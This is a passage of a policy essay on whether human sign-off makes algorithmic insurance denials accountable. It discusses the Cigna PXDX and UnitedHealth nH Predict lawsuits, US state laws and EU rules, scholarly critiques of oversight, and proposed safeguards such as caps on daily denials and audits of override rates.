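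The surviving claims don't require the patients to show that Cigna owed them a different answer, so they resemble the right to a human decision that Susienka defends. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed deadlines of 29 October for the patients to ask to represent everyone in their position and March 2027 for the last written arguments on that request. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

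UnitedHealth stated in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that the patients may pursue only their claims that the company broke this contract and acted in bad faith. The order requires UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, what it was for, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, but not its source code. The judge also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company changed more than its software that year, so the rise can't be attributed to the forecasts alone.

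When the patients asked who had been involved in ending coverage, UnitedHealth replied that naming all the medical directors and care coordinators would mean identifying thousands of current and former employees. With that many people involved, each could reasonably think someone else had made the judgment.

No court has ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for the patients' request to sue as a class and 6 December 2027 as the approximate trial date. On 1 September the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer and required both sides to propose new dates, so the trial may be delayed.

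### American laws that reserve denials for clinicians

California's legislature responded to cases like these with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025. Insurers may still use AI in reviewing requests for care, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician may make that determination, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. The tool itself may not base its output solely on data about groups of other patients. Other states have passed related laws:

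| State | In force from | Main rule for denials |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | September 2025 | No automated system may make the determination, wholly or partly |
| Maryland | October 2025 | The tool may not replace the role of a clinician |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial |
| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial, using independent judgement |

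The wording of these laws affects how easily an insurer can comply. An insurer could meet Nebraska's rule by adding any second basis for the denial, and a doctor's glance at the diagnosis code might count. Arizona's rule is harder to satisfy with a batch signature, because it also forbids the medical director from relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. None of these laws specifies how long a review should take.

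There is little published evidence yet on whether laws requiring a human decider have changed denials, and California's history is discouraging. Well before SB 1120, state law allowed only licensed clinicians to deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. The Cigna patients are suing partly under that older rule. Cigna used PXDX for years while the rule was in force, and it maintains that it complied because doctors approved each denial. SB 1120 improves on the older rule by listing what the clinician must consider, which gives regulators something to check.

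State laws also don't cover many patients. About two-thirds of Americans with insurance through work are in plans their employers fund themselves, which state insurance law generally can't regulate. Federal rules govern Medicare Advantage. In 2024 the federal Medicare agency told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end the care based on the prediction alone. The guidance addresses almost exactly the issue in the nH Predict dispute, but it came two years after Lokken's coverage stopped.

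In January 2026 the same agency began its own experiment, in which technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain procedures under traditional Medicare in six states. A licensed clinician has to make each refusal, but the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves. Even if a clinician has the file and enough time to review it, she works for a firm that earns more when she refuses a request.

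### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and to stop the system. The article names automation bias as something overseers should remain aware of. For systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

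A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case. PXDX would largely satisfy a literal reading of Article 14, since any doctor can understand a list of codes and nothing on the screen stops her from declining to sign. To object, a regulator would have to rely on the word "effectively". Being aware of automation bias may not help much. Researchers told some airline pilots that they were accountable, and those pilots did no better at catching faulty automation than the others.

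These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as border control, courts and emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which include many medical devices. Military systems are exempt. For private health insurance, the list covers tools that assess risk and set prices but doesn't mention tools that refuse claims, so a tool like PXDX might not be subject to the duties in Europe.

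Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

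Companies may try to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a human signature. European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture doesn't count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after seeing her score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it, even though someone at the bank formally refused the loan. By that reasoning, a forecast that staff almost never depart from could count as the decision, even if an employee signs the letter.

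### Do oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world and found two problems. People mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they judge advice poorly and tend to defer to it when it's bad and override it when it's good. The policies also make flawed tools seem acceptable. A legislature that would never let an unreliable algorithm detain people may approve it once a person has the last word, and the agency and the software company can then blame that person when something goes wrong.

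The experiments on advice mostly support Green's first point. People in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed were only slightly better than chance at telling good AI advice from bad. His second point is harder to test, but the Home Office's defence of its immigration tool, IPIC, relies heavily on staff being able to reject the tool's recommendations.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting one, and to show by experiment that people can oversee it. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case. Under that rule, an insurer that wanted to use PXDX would have to show that a doctor who sees only codes catches wrongful denials, and I doubt it could.

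*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, describes how people who oversee automated systems may take the blame when those systems fail. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the system. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots mishandled a plane that they had rarely had to fly by hand at that height. Much of the public discussion was about their mistakes.

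A more recent example is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected her more than five seconds before the crash but kept changing how it classified her, and Uber had switched off emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, who investigators said had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but so was the design, which gave her little to do except watch the road and relied on her alone for emergency braking.

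Cigna's medical directors don't quite fit Elish's description, because patients have sued the company rather than the doctors, although news reports named several of the doctors. If the reports about the 1% target are true, the care coordinators at naviHealth were in a harder position. They answered to their managers for departing from the forecast and had to explain to families why coverage was ending. The Minnesota court has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records of their performance, pay and discipline going back to November 2017, which may show how much freedom they had. Outsiders may overlook these pressures when they assign blame. In the 2026 experiment on teams, people held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when the teammate was an AI.

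### The reply from defenders of human oversight

Defenders can point out that catching errors is only one purpose of involving a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price list several others, including giving reasons, respecting the dignity of the person affected, taking responsibility, and slowing the process down. They accept that lawmakers often add a person without defining the role, and then blame that person for failing at it. They propose defining the role and giving the person what it requires.

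Slow review mattered at Cigna because the expense of reading files kept the company from refusing small claims, even when the readers weren't especially good at spotting mistakes. A law that allowed fully automated refusals would have let every insurer avoid that expense.

The lawsuits also support the defenders' case. If no contract or law had said that doctors would decide, the current claims would have had little legal basis. Green could answer that the patients who sued Cigna and UnitedHealth in 2023 will wait until at least late 2027 for a trial, and that Lokken has died. Still, a patient with a right to a human decision can enforce it after a company violates it, which would be impossible without that right.

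People also catch errors when the conditions are right. The outside reviewer in van Terheyden's case had his medical record and no connection with Cigna, and reached the correct answer. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues argue that an overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to do the job, and the right intentions. Cigna's second doctor had the power and presumably the facts. Whatever his intentions, he worked for the company that would have to pay, and he upheld a refusal that made no sense.

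### What a rule would need

#### Enough time for each case

If Cigna's doctors had spent four minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, the work would have taken 20,000 hours, enough to occupy about 60 doctors full time for the two months. In a later ProPublica article (reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public insurance), Cigna medical director Debby Day described a four-minute target for requests made before treatment. Colleagues told her they couldn't do the cases well in that time.

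A legal minimum review time would be easy to evade, since a doctor can leave a file open during lunch. A daily cap on the denials one person may sign would be harder to evade. At 60 a day, a doctor working eight hours would have eight minutes for each, the same as the immigration official with 60 files. A cap would also make some denials unprofitable, and insurers would pass part of the cost of those claims on to their customers.

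#### Access to the file

The reviewer has to see information the tool didn't use, such as the patient's medical notes. A medical director who looks at the same codes as the computer can only repeat its work, just as the people checking the target list at Minab could not find an error in the database itself. Software can record whether she opened the notes before signing, and the insurer could include this in the denial letter. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. More might appeal if they learned from the letter that nobody had read their records.

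#### Freedom to refuse

An employer can make the right to overrule a tool worthless without removing it, for example by setting a 1% target or by asking for reasons only when staff disagree. A rule could forbid employers to tie pay, promotion or discipline to how often an employee agrees with a tool, and could require that any written reasons be asked for whether the employee accepts or rejects a recommendation. It would also have to cover speed targets, because agreeing is nearly always faster, and an overseer who can reject a recommendation only by falling behind has something close to a pseudo-choice. Day said that Cigna threatened to fire her for working too slowly.

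#### Audits of the override rate

A regulator can learn something from how often people overrule a tool. If an office refuses 300,000 claims and never overrules the computer, that alone is reason to worry. But less extreme rates are ambiguous. Suppose two offices each handle 10,000 recommendations and correctly overrule 300, so both have an override rate of 3%. In the first, the tool made 300 mistakes and the staff caught them all. In the second, it made 1,500 and the staff missed 1,200.

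An auditor could tell the two offices apart by drawing 400 accepted recommendations at random from each and having independent clinicians judge them from the full file, without seeing what the tool had advised. The clinicians would find no mistakes in the first office's sample and about 50 in the second's. The auditor could also plant recommendations known to be wrong, as airports do with images of fake weapons in luggage scans, and count how many the reviewers catch. The auditor would need to remove these cases before a real patient received a letter.

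The regulator shouldn't turn the override rate into a target. Staff who had to overrule the tool 5% of the time would find 5% of cases to overrule, and the easiest to pick would be those where nobody was likely to complain.
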